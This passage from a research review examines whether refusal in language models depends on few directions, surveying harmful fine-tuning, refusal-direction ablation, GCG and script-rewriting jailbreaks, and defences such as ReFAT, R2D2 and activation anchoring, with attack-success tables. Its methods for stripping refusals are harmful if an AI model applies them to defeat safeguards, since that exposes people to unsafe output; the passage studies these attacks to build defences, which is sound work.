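After the harmless fine-tuning, the greatest sensitivity in part of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues argue that this increase disrupts the route from recognising harm to refusing. But the increase could be an effect of weakened refusal rather than its cause, because the gradient for a refusal is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows as the model becomes less certain, whatever the reason.

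They also copied the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. The last layer's activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference wherever fine-tuning had done the damage. Training on ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to zero, which is better evidence that the fine-tuned model could still detect harm.

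*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) calculates a fragility score before fine-tuning. The score adds up the separation between harmful and harmless prompts over all layers, giving more weight to later layers and to separation that doesn't lie along the usual refusal direction. Among the models that were initially safe, the one with the lowest score complied least with harmful requests after training on 200 harmless examples. This is weak support for the idea that concentrated refusals are more easily lost, because the fine-tuning test covered only seven models and the score tends to increase with the number of layers. The score also doesn't measure how few directions refusal depends on.

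The clearest evidence against the idea comes from Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training and found that the six strongest directions of the change in each weight matrix were enough to reproduce its safety. They then strengthened only those directions. With $W_0$ for the original weights, $\Delta W$ for the change from safety training and $P_6$ for the projection onto the six directions, the new weights are

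$$W_0+\Delta W+1.25\,P_6\,\Delta W .$$

One method multiplies the six largest singular values of the safety update $\Delta W$ by 2.25, which concentrates the update and lowers its stable rank. Refusals then survived later fine-tuning better, the opposite of what we would expect if concentration made them fragile. With the scaling, the attack success rate was 7% instead of 52% after fine-tuning on a harmless instruction dataset, and 9% instead of 63% after fine-tuning on openly harmful examples. The model still learned mathematics almost as well as it did without the scaling. The strength of the safety update seems to have mattered more than how many directions it occupied.

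### Are there many ways to undo refusal?

If later training could undo refusal only by changing a few weights or layers, protecting those should be enough to preserve refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples, which removed nearly all refusals. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests survived, as it did in WildGuard. Classifiers trained on the original activations could still rank most harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.995, but the scores had shifted so far that the original cutoff often classified prompts little better than chance.

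The team then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned when they did this at about layer 15 of 32, which suggested that fine-tuning had damaged the layers up to that point. They froze the first 18 layers and repeated the harmful fine-tuning. Refusals disappeared again, and restoring them now required replacing activations at layer 27 or 28. The other five models also lost nearly all their refusals after harmful fine-tuning, even though the team had frozen the layers identified in the same way. Freezing did make the replies of all six models less harmful, and many of the replies that were not explicit refusals contained legal or ethical warnings.

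Freezing worked better when harmful examples were rare. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, Llama still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests, but with 15 it refused only 8 to 14%. Protecting a particular region can therefore help against accidental contamination, but not against someone trying to remove refusals.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, argue that such defences fail because many weight changes can undo safety in a large network. When they kept the weights within a small distance of their original values, harmful training still raised the share of harmful replies from 8% to 73%, while the distance hardly changed. They also restricted each weight change to a randomly chosen rank-one subspace, and harmful training succeeded in every trial. This is evidence against the idea that only a few special changes can undo refusal. It doesn't show that any single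 direction in weight space would work, because a rank-one change to a large matrix still leaves thousands of numbers free to vary.

Their defence constrains the model's final activation instead of its weights. For a harmful request $x'$, called an anchor, fine-tuning includes the penalty

$$\lVert h_\theta(x')-h_{\text{ref}}(x')\rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_\theta$ is the current model's last-layer activation at the end of the prompt and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's. No later layer can undo this constraint. When the team applied the same penalty to earlier layers, more than half of the replies to harmful requests were still harmful. In the last layer, it reduced the share from 68% to 6%, and a single anchor worked about as well as eight.

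One anchor could protect against requests it didn't resemble because harmful requests lie near one another in the last layer. Their mean squared distance from the anchor was about 2.5, compared with 6.8 for harmless requests. After taking square roots, a typical harmful request was about 60% as far from the anchor as a harmless one, so the cluster is compact but far from a single point. Here, that compactness made refusals easier to preserve. The defence works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies it, so it can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

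### Does safety have its own subspace?

The idea of a concentrated safety mechanism assumes that some directions matter more for safety than for other skills. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest directions of the weight change from alignment training and kept only the part of later fine-tuning that lay along them. Mathematics training restricted in this way improved mathematics more than training restricted to random directions. Harmful training restricted in the same way also made the models more harmful. Any training along these directions seems to have a large effect.

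In the opposite test, the team removed those directions from fine-tuning on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. The weight changes from useful and harmful training also overlapped more with each other than either did with the change from alignment. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from harmful training and alignment should have overlapped most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions.

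These results make it unlikely that the strongest alignment directions are specific to safety, but they can't rule out a smaller safety component. Fine-tuning also increased harmfulness only modestly. In one Qwen model, fine-tuning on the mixture raised it from 1.55 to 2.16 on a five-point scale, so a selective improvement would have been hard to detect.

Some defences based on subspaces do seem to work. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports one that preserves safety while improving performance on the new task. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and trained small edits to its activations, penalising any part of an edit that fell inside a refusal subspace. The resulting models complied with about as few harmful requests as the originals and still performed well on the new tasks.

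These successes don't require a subspace used only for safety, as long as the model can learn the new task in other directions. Harmless training doesn't reward removing refusals, so blocking the easiest way for it to change the refusal subspace may be enough. Harmful training rewards any change that produces compliance, and the results from Lee and Lu's teams suggest that it will usually produce compliance some other way.

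None of these experiments varies concentration while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could run such an experiment by giving the same harmless fine-tuning to the models that Labunets trained with 1 to 16 refusal openings, starting from checkpoints with similar refusal rates. If concentration makes refusals fragile, the models with the lowest stable rank should lose their refusals first.

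## Does a compact, well-separated harmful cluster make a model safer?

Some fine-tuning results suggest that compression can help. Using a single anchor request, or strengthening six directions in each weight matrix, did much to preserve refusals, so refusal may be easier to reinforce when there are few targets to strengthen.

A tight cluster should also make attacks harder, because fewer harmful requests lie near the boundary. Suppose a model refuses every request whose activation falls on the harmful side of a boundary. An attacker has to push an activation across, and can start with the harmful request nearest the boundary. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 1 and a boundary 2.5 units from the harmful mean, about six harmful requests in 1,000 are already on the harmless side. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.1, the nearest of the 1,000 is typically still about 2.2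 units from the boundary. Compression therefore adds the most distance for the requests that were easiest to attack.

However, most attackers change the input and not the activation. Let $m$ be the distance from an activation to the boundary, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which the network magnifies a change in its input. A change $\delta$ then moves the activation by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$, so crossing the boundary requires

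$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{m}{L}.$$

A tighter cluster raises $m$ for the weakest requests but doesn't limit $L$. A network that maps similar inputs from different classes to distant points has to greatly magnify some small changes in the input.

### Collapsed image classifiers under attack

Papyan and colleagues measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network change its answer. They applied it to 100 test images for each of their 21 combinations of dataset and network. Fooling the networks took larger changes as collapse progressed, and most of the increase came after the training error had reached zero. Over that period, the median increase was 2.5% of the image's size (the length of its vector of pixel values). The mean increase was 24.5%, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest.

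This shows that robustness and collapse increased together, but longer training could have caused both. A network can also become more robust and still be easy to fool. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested this by attacking networks that had already collapsed. They trained two standard network designs for 400 epochs on small colour images, then changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Random changes of similar size barely disturbed the collapsed geometry, but changes chosen by an attack reduced the networks' accuracy to zero.

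Su and colleagues found that the attacked images "leap" to another class instead of landing in the empty space between clusters, so tight, evenly spaced clusters had not made it hard to get from one to another. With ten classes, the centred class means are about 96 degrees apart, yet the mean of the attacked images that a network assigned to a class usually lay within a small angle of that class's original mean. The attacked images were more scattered than the originals, and their means varied in length, but the network still represented them much like ordinary members of the wrong class.

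They then used adversarial training, which generates new attacks on the images throughout training and teaches the network to classify the attacked images correctly. These networks also collapsed. The class means for the attacked images ended up in the same places as those for the original images, although the attacked images were more spread out. Both these networks and the fragile ones have compact clusters for the original images, but attacked images land in the right cluster only in the adversarially trained networks.

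TRADES, a second method for training robust networks, trains a network to classify the original images correctly and to give similar predictions for the attacked ones. It produced robust networks without neural collapse. Their within-class spread, relative to the distance between classes, was about ten times as large as after adversarial training. So collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness, at least in image classifiers.

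Images outside the training set did not collapse even after standard training, and after robust training they were further from collapse. An attacker's prompt is also new to the model, so a tight cluster of training prompts may not help much in predicting how the model will represent it. In the standard networks, the attack affected early layers less than late ones. Assigning each attacked image to the nearest class mean in an early layer gave the right answer about 40% of the time, although the full network was always wrong, so the attack left some correct information that later layers did not use.

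### Measuring the distance between clusters

Attackers of language models can rewrite an entire request, so they aren't limited to tiny changes. The best evidence that separation helps against them comes from Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*. They measured the gap between safe and harmful prompts with the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much two distributions $p$ and $q$ overlap:

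$$D_B=-\ln\int\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx .$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows without limit as the overlap disappears. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$, covariances $\Sigma_p$ and $\Sigma_q$, and average covariance $\Sigma$, it equals

$$D_B=\tfrac18(\mu_p-\mu_q)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_p-\mu_q)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{\det\Sigma}{\sqrt{\det\Sigma_p\,\det\Sigma_q}} .$$

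The first term measures the distance between the means relative to the scatter, and the second measures how much the two scatters differ. If the scatters are the same, only the first term remains. In that case, along a single axis with the means $d$ standard deviations apart, $D_B=d^2/8=1/(4\,\mathrm{NC1})$. A rise in $D_B$ can therefore indicate the same change as a fall in NC1, and neither measure shows whether a cluster became tighter or moved farther away.

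The second term causes another problem. If two round clouds in a plane have the same centre but standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, $D_B$ is still about 1.6.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues also explain the separation theoretically. They show that several common training methods estimate a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between preferred and rejected replies. As the model learns to favour the preferred replies and avoid the rejected ones, it implicitly learns to classify prompts as safe or harmful, which separates the two groups of prompts. According to the theory, the separation should be greater when the training data contrasts compliance with refusal than when it consists of ordinary preferences between replies.

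Papernotes, a site that explains research papers, gives these results for Qwen2.5-1.5B in its summary of the paper. KLDO is the paper's own method, and the others already existed. SALAD and AdvBench are both sets of harmful prompts.

| Training method | $D_B$ | Attack success on AdvBench (%) | Attack success on SALAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| KTO | 4.25 | 1.0 | 56.9 |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.2 | 49.8 |
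| BCO | 11.77 | 0.6 | 45.4 |

The study covered five models. Papernotes reports a correlation of −0.82 between $D_B$ and attack success on SALAD, so models with more separation were generally harder to attack.

Even the smallest distance in the table is wide. If the two groups are normal with equal spread, a $D_B$ of 4.10 puts their means 5.7 standard deviations apart, and a boundary halfway between them would misclassify only about 0.2% of prompts. Yet the model trained with DPO failed on 59% of SALAD prompts, which overlap between the measured clusters can't explain. Either many SALAD prompts fall outside the harmful cluster, or the model answers them even though they fall inside it.

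### Does the correlation survive changes in data and method?

The type of training data affects both separation and robustness. With KLDO, switching from preference data to compliance–refusal data raised Qwen's $D_B$ from 3.34 to 9.19 and its overall robustness score from 61 to 92. For Llama 3.2, $D_B$ rose from 4.53 to 5.75 and the robustness score from 31 to 95. Separation and robustness rose together in both models, but Llama's robustness rose more than Qwen's even though its $D_B$ rose much less. A given $D_B$ therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of safety across models.

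In a larger comparison, *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in 22 ways each. Four were existing methods. The other 18 combined six divergences with three sources of feedback: written compliance–refusal examples, a reward model's scores for the model's own replies, or both. The tests included SALAD and AdvBench prompts that an automated attack had optimised.

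Their combined robustness score includes $D_B$ itself, so comparing the two would be circular. The table instead gives correlations between $D_B$ and attack success rates, calculated from the published results. The second and fourth rows leave out the seven methods that used only a reward model, so every remaining method learned from the written examples.

| Model | Methods | Correlation with SALAD | Correlation with optimised AdvBench |
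|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | All 22 | −0.75 | −0.78 |
| 7B | 15 that used written examples | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| 1.5B | All 22 | −0.73 | −0.88 |
| 1.5B | 15 that used written examples | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The correlation holds when the written data stays the same and only the method changes, though it is weaker in the smaller model. Training with only a reward model produced little separation and usually poor robustness. GRPO, an existing method of this type, lowered $D_B$ from 1.16 to 0.66 in the 1.5B model, and 98% of the optimised attacks on that model succeeded.

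There are large exceptions, however. Two versions of the 1.5B model had almost the same $D_B$, 12.48 and 12.42, but attacks from SALAD succeeded 10% of the time against one and 63% against the other. In the 7B model, two methods that used only a reward model also reached similar $D_B$ values, 6.31 and 6.44, but SALAD attacks succeeded 17% of the time with the first and 70% with the second. Even against the version with the greatest separation of all, 18.04, they succeeded 30% of the time.

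The team also measured $D_B$ in these models before and after one stage of training, a comparison that is rarely available. In the 1.5B model, $D_B$ rose from 1.16 to as much as 22.11. If the clusters were normally distributed with equal spread along one axis, NC1 would have fallen from about 0.22 to 0.01. That is a large move toward neural collapse, whether the clusters tightened or moved apart. The training also taught base models to answer harmless questions, so some of the change may not come from learning to refuse.

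A more basic difficulty is that the researchers measured the distance between last-layer activations at the prompt's final token. Those activations have to differ between prompts the model will refuse and prompts it will answer. $D_B$ could therefore reflect how well a model has learned to refuse, in which case the correlation wouldn't show that separation protects the model.

Evidence from later fine-tuning has the same limitation. In *Q-realign*, the models that lost separation also became sharply more harmful. The fine-tuned models also refused much less often when the researchers produced replies directly from intermediate layers. But in the earlier guard-model experiment, WildGuard became easier to attack even though its class separation increased slightly.

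A stronger test would change the separation directly. *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation* describes a fine-tuning method that increases the distance between harmful and safe prompts, and reports that it makes models safer. This supports the margin argument. However, the paper also notes that attackers have exploited the separation by pushing harmful activations towards the safe side. A clear direction to push in helps an attacker who has access to the activations, even if a wider gap requires a longer push.

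### Simplifying the boundary on purpose

Some safety methods edit a model's activations, which is easiest when a flat boundary separates harmful from harmless requests. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, tried to simplify this boundary. They found that a curved boundary separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, which could explain why edits that stopped plain harmful requests often failed against jailbreaks.

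They also claim to prove that a concept can't be removed perfectly when its boundary is curved. According to their theorem, the least damaging way to make activations independent of harmfulness is to replace every activation with the average activation, which destroys all other information. This can't be true in general. Suppose one coordinate records whether a request is harmful and another, independent of the first, records its language. Setting the first coordinate to its average removes all information about harm and leaves the information about language intact.

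The method, COCA, doesn't depend on that theorem. GPT-4o rewrote the refusals in the training data so that each one names the harmful concepts in the request, checks them, and then refuses. The team trained models on 10,000 of these refusals and 60,000 ordinary examples, using two techniques that learn edits to activations. The better one, LoFiT, adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads. The table shows average attack success over six kinds of jailbreak.

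| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoFiT with ordinary refusals | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| LoFiT with another kind of safety reasoning | 17.1 | 18.6 |
| LoFiT with COCA | 10.4 | 16.9 |
| Representation rerouting, without COCA | 7.8 | 6.6 |

COCA did not achieve this by refusing more of everything. In Qwen, the refusal rate on 250 safe prompts dropped from 32.8% to 21.2%.

It is less clear that the protection comes from a simpler boundary. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations from a middle layer of Llama, in which COCA separates helpful requests from harmful ones and brings jailbreaks closer to ordinary harmful requests. But the models also write out their reasoning before they reply, which could explain the protection too. Another form of written reasoning gave most of the same protection, and in Qwen its score was less than two points from COCA's.

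Representation rerouting did better still, and it works in almost the opposite way, by sending harmful activations in random directions. Yang, Chen and colleagues note that it makes refusals incoherent, a drawback the table doesn't show. Even so, its low attack success rate suggests that a defence can work without gathering harmful requests around one common target.

One of COCA's control experiments gives similar evidence. It replaced the specific concepts with a single generic one, such as "violation of ethical guidelines", for every unsafe prompt, so all harmful requests had the same label, as they would in a training set designed to cause neural collapse. Attack success rose for all six kinds of jailbreak, and by more than 30 percentage points for two of them. COCA therefore seems to benefit from making the model identify what is harmful about each request. The boundary between harmful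 and harmless requests can be simple even if the harmful requests remain different from one another.

### Requests that never reach the cluster

Even a wide gap between harmful and safe requests protects a model only against requests whose activations land on the harmful side, and many attacks avoid that side. In the toy model from Jain and colleagues, successful jailbreaks had activations like those of safe inputs, just as adversarially altered images have activations like those of another class.

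*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) reports that the difference between a model's activations for safe and harmful responses shrinks as the model writes its reply. A large distance at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will still separate them several sentences later.

A harmful request can still be detectable from a model's activations when the model fails to refuse it. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes a small classifier that uses the final layer's activations and substantially increases refusals of malicious prompts that the model's own safety training misses. As with other probes, the classifier may be relying partly on wording rather than harmfulness. But if the harm is recognisable and the model answers anyway, moving the harmful and harmless clusters further apart addresses the wrong problem.

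Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, examined this kind of failure in ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests in each of three languages. Bin Safi then rewrote the requests in different characters without changing their meaning. The models refused an average of 93 to 98% of the requests in their usual written form, but only 25 to 48% after rewriting.

To test whether an inability to read the rewritten text could explain the result, Bin Safi showed each model a rewritten request with four possible meanings and measured the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. The model didn't have to write a reply, so refusing couldn't affect the outcome. The three wrong options closely resembled the right one, and the correct answer appeared in every position in turn. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and rewriting method that gave usable results, the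 models identified the meaning more than 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

In normal use, the same models responded to the meaning of the rewritten requests, whether by answering or by refusing, much less often than they identified it. The gap ranged from 22 to 80.5 percentage points. Identifying a request's meaning roughly doubled the chance of a refusal, but the models still failed to refuse 82% of the requests they had identified.

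Most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. More than half of the replies to rewritten requests were off topic, and only 1.0% of all 12,000 replies in the study contained specific harmful content. Counting every missing refusal as a successful attack would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. The problem may be smaller in more capable models, since the largest model refused 74 to 86% of the rewritten requests. However, a 1-billion-parameter model refused more than several larger ones did.

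Bin Safi also removed the refusal direction computed from requests in their usual form. In Gemma 2 9B, this stopped all refusals of requests rewritten one way, but only 29% of refusals of those rewritten another way. In Llama 3.2 3B, it stopped at most 2% of refusals. When these models refuse a rewritten request, they may therefore rely on a different signal from the one that separates ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones.

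Models often refused again when they first converted the request to its usual form and then answered the converted version. This raised the refusal rate in 11 of 15 tests, recovering as much as 79% of the drop, and it worked better when the model converted the text more accurately. The models' existing training could still lead them to refuse once the request was in a form that the training covered.

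## Does adversarial training spread refusal over more dimensions?

If refusals are fragile because they depend on only a few directions, a model that has learned to withstand attacks should depend on more. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it, offers a way to check. The results don't show a simple link between robustness and the number of directions. Training with perturbed activations seems to have concentrated refusal further, and training on constantly updated jailbreaks left one measure of refusal's dimension unchanged. The best evidence of added dimensions comes from methods that deliberately remove refusal directions during training.

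Su and colleagues could attack images by changing each pixel slightly, but a token in a prompt can only be replaced with another token. Adversarial training for language models therefore either searches for tokens that work as an attack or perturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs a middle layer. Let $f$ be the layers up to that point and $g$ the layers after it. For prompts $x_i$ with correct replies $y_i$, training solves

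$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner step uses gradients to find the small shift $\delta_i$ that makes the correct reply least likely. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the correct reply despite the shift. Embedding-level adversarial training works the same way but adds the shift to the vectors for the input tokens, before the first layer. Shifts at a deeper layer might have the same effect as attacks that nobody has written yet.

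In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied each method to Llama-2-7B-chat. Their latent adversarial training perturbed the residual stream at the fourth layer, which they expected to spread refusal over more directions. To test this, they paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, took the difference in activations for each pair, and calculated how much of the variance in these differences each singular direction explained. They also ablated refusal directions and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

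| Model | Variance in the top two components (%) | Refusals after ablating its own direction (%, with 95% interval) | After ablating the original model's direction (%) | After ablating the latent model's direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49 + 5 | 20.4 (16.9–23.9) | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-level training | 44 + 5 | 38.1 (33.9–42.3) | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| Latent training | 54 + 20 | 16.9 (13.7–20.1) | 25.8 | 16.9 |

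Latent training put about 74% of the variance into two components, compared with 54% in the original model. The strongest components' shares correspond to stable ranks of about 1.9 after latent training, 2.0 in the original model and 2.3 after embedding-level training. When each model's own refusal direction was removed, the latent-trained model kept the fewest refusals, the original kept more, and the embedding-trained model kept the most. This seems to support the idea that concentration makes refusals fragile.

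But the intervals for the latent and original models overlap, and their refusal rates differ by 3.5 points, or about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two samples as independent. The data therefore don't establish Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that latent training made the model more vulnerable to attacks using its own refusal direction.

An attacker doesn't have to use the direction computed from the target model, and the latent-trained model's direction removed more refusals from the other two models than their own directions did. It lowered the embedding-trained model's refusal rate to 13.7%, from 38.1% with that model's own direction, so most of that model's apparent resistance came from a poorly chosen direction. Under the most damaging direction tested on each model, the original refused 10.8% of requests, the embedding-trained model 13.7% and the latent-trained model 16.9%. By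 this measure the latent-trained model, the most concentrated of the three, is also the most robust, and its interval doesn't overlap with the original's. Abbas and colleagues did not test the embedding-trained model's direction on it, though, and that direction might have done more damage.

They suggest that latent training gives the model a more precise representation of refusal that a single vector can approximate better. This would explain why the model's refusal direction transfers so well. The role of the second component is less clear, because they never ablated two directions together. It could also reflect differences in wording, since the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets.

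### Training against attacks that keep changing

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), from the creators of HarmBench, trains on attacks written in actual text. It keeps a pool of harmful requests with adversarial suffixes and improves the suffixes with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, used a pool of 180 cases. At each training step, they gave eight of these cases five rounds of GCG, then updated the model to reduce

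$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{away}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{toward}} .$$

The first term trains the model on ordinary conversations. The "away" term lowers the probability of each token in a harmful reply until it drops below about 0.7%. The "toward" term raises the probability of a fixed refusal. Every attack in the pool therefore has the same target refusal, and Labunets links this kind of repetition to concentrated refusals.

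The team trained base Mistral-7B in this way for 500 steps and trained another copy on ordinary conversations only. For the main comparison, they generated GCG attacks once and reused them on every checkpoint. They also regenerated attacks for three R2D2 checkpoints, using both GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training step | R2D2, reused attacks | R2D2, new GCG attacks | R2D2, new AutoDAN attacks | R2D2, safe prompts refused | Ordinary training, reused attacks |
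|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 0 | not tested | not tested | 100 | 57.0 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 15.8 | 66 | 58.8 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 27.0 | 23 | 57.8 |

The early success is misleading because at step 50 the model also refused all 60 everyday requests in a separate test. By step 500, it gave at least partly helpful answers to 87% of those requests. But new GCG attacks then succeeded 61.3% of the time, so the model was much less safe than it had seemed against the reused attacks.

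### What did the effective rank measure?

Lan and colleagues found that the effective rank stayed near 1.24 throughout R2D2 training. They calculated it with Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula, but with squared singular values, on a matrix of harmful-minus-safe mean differences with one row for each combination of layer and token position. One direction held at least 95% of the matrix's energy at every checkpoint. The model trained on ordinary conversations had almost the same effective rank, although the reused attacks succeeded against it far more often, so this measure doesn't explain why R2D2 was more robust.

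The effective rank could also miss an increase in the number of directions that control refusal. Each row is an average over all the prompts, so if fraud and weapons requests came to trigger refusal along different directions, the average would not show it. Long rows also dominate the result. Two perpendicular rows of equal length have an effective rank of 2, but if one is ten times as long as the other, the effective rank is 1.06.

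Length matters because activations usually grow from layer to layer. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) plots activations for a related Mistral chat model. The activations for its prompts span a range a few hundred times as wide at layer 24 as at layer 0. If the mean differences grow similarly, the early layers contribute almost nothing to the effective rank.

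Yet late in training, Lan and colleagues found the best controlling direction in an early layer. At each checkpoint, they looked for a direction that moved activations between the harmful and safe groups when added or removed, without changing the model's predictions on safe prompts too much. The best candidate was at layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, but at layer 0 by step 250. Its score for moving safe prompts towards refusal dropped from about 0.97 to 0.20. The late-layer directions may have kept separating the two groups but changed predictions on safe prompts too much to be selected, so refusal didn't necessarily move to layer 0.

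The ablation results cast doubt on whether the layer-0 direction is a refusal direction in the usual sense. Removing a refusal direction should make a model comply more often, but at step 500, removing this one lowered attack success from 25% to 0.3% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 23% to 36%. Removing three directions at the same layer raised those refusals to 97%. Lan and colleagues interpret this to mean that a few directions control refusal and that this control is tied to the model's usefulness. But removing directions at the first layer also removes information about the prompt from every later layer, which could stop the adversarial suffixes from working and make the model refuse most prompts.

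The paper also tests whether robustness depends on how far the directions rotate. By step 500, the largest angle between the three main directions and their starting positions was 43 degrees with R2D2 and 53 degrees with ordinary training, so the directions had rotated further in the less robust model. All of these results come from one training run of each kind.

### Removing the refusal direction during training

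Yu and colleagues proposed refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), a method that takes less compute, after finding that several kinds of jailbreak suppress the refusal direction. They applied four attacks to 400 HarmBench requests in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For attacks that succeeded, they compared the average activation with and without the attack. The shift pointed away from refusal much more than chance would predict. Some of this alignment is unsurprising because they selected successful attacks, where the model was about to answer. The same selection effect occurred in the toy model from Jain and colleagues.

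While a model processed a successful jailbreak, Yu and colleagues reset the part of each activation along the refusal direction to its average for the same requests without the attack. Attack success fell sharply, and scores on general tests hardly changed. Restoring the direction is therefore enough to bring back refusal, but the experiment doesn't show that suppressing it is all the attacks do. The reset adds a refusal signal, and Arditi and colleagues found that such a signal can make models refuse even harmless requests.

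ReFAT uses ablation as a substitute for searching for attacks. Every four training steps, it takes 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and recomputes the refusal direction at each layer. For a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$, and a harmless request $x'$ with helpful answer $y'$, it then reduces

$$-\,p\log P(y\mid x,\tilde H)-(1-p)\log P(y\mid x,H)-\log P(y'\mid x').$$

$H$ stands for the ordinary activations and $\tilde H$ for the activations with the refusal direction removed. With $p=0.5$, the model has to refuse without the direction about half the time. The team usually removed the direction from the last three-quarters of the layers and did not remove it for harmless requests. Because ReFAT needs no search, it takes about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2.

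The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three automated judges. The ablation attack replaces each activation's component along the refusal direction with that component's average over harmless prompts.

| Training | Llama, ablation | Llama, GCG | Mistral, ablation | Mistral, GCG | Gemma, ablation | Gemma, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.3 | 27.1 | 85.6 | 63.5 | 92.8 | 61.4 |
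| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8 | 28.3 | 70.0 | 57.5 | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 22.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Embedding-level | 36.5 | 11.8 | 67.2 | 19.9 | 64.4 | 14.9 |
| Latent | 45.0 | 9.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 10.4 | 13.3 | 21.1 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 11.6 |

Latent adversarial training reduced the success rate of GCG attacks on Llama by two-thirds, but ablating one direction still bypassed its refusals 45% of the time. Embedding-level adversarial training also made Mistral more resistant to GCG but left it vulnerable to ablation. A model can therefore become much harder to jailbreak with prompts while its refusals still depend heavily on one direction.

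ReFAT was the only method that gave strong protection against ablation in all three models, but the test used almost the same intervention as the training. Yu and colleagues' examples also suggest that the removed direction still has some influence. With the direction ablated, the trained Llama opened one reply with a playful remark about an "old 'don't do this' alert" before refusing. The model may have learned to refuse later in its reply, which wouldn't require more refusal directions at the end of the prompt. Some GCG suffixes still worked by pushing the model into Italian or slang, far from the English instructions used to compute the direction.

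Other teams have had less success with ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues retrained eight models with it and let the attacker choose the most effective layer. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B gave a harm score of 0.80 without a defence, 0.73 with ReFAT and 0.61 with latent training. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce its reported results. Part of the problem may be that ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction during training. DeepRefusal, a successor introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), uses a fixed direction because a recomputed one proved very unstable.

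### How many directions must an attacker remove?

An attacker can remove a refusal direction, compute a new one from the altered model, and repeat until refusals stop. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) tried this on versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and counted the removals needed to be reasonably sure that the model refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests.

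The original model needed four removals, and a version with ordinary training on the same examples needed five. The ReFAT model needed 9 after one pass through the data and 12 after three. The team also used gradients to search for the most damaging set of directions. With 16 directions chosen this way removed, the original model refused 27% of harmful requests and the one-pass ReFAT model refused 76%.

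This is the best evidence that adversarial training can make refusal depend on more directions, but refusing by a wider margin could produce the same pattern, as in the earlier example with two coordinates. Before any ablation, the ReFAT models refused all the harmful requests and 21 to 24% of the harmless ones, while the original model refused 8% of the harmless ones.

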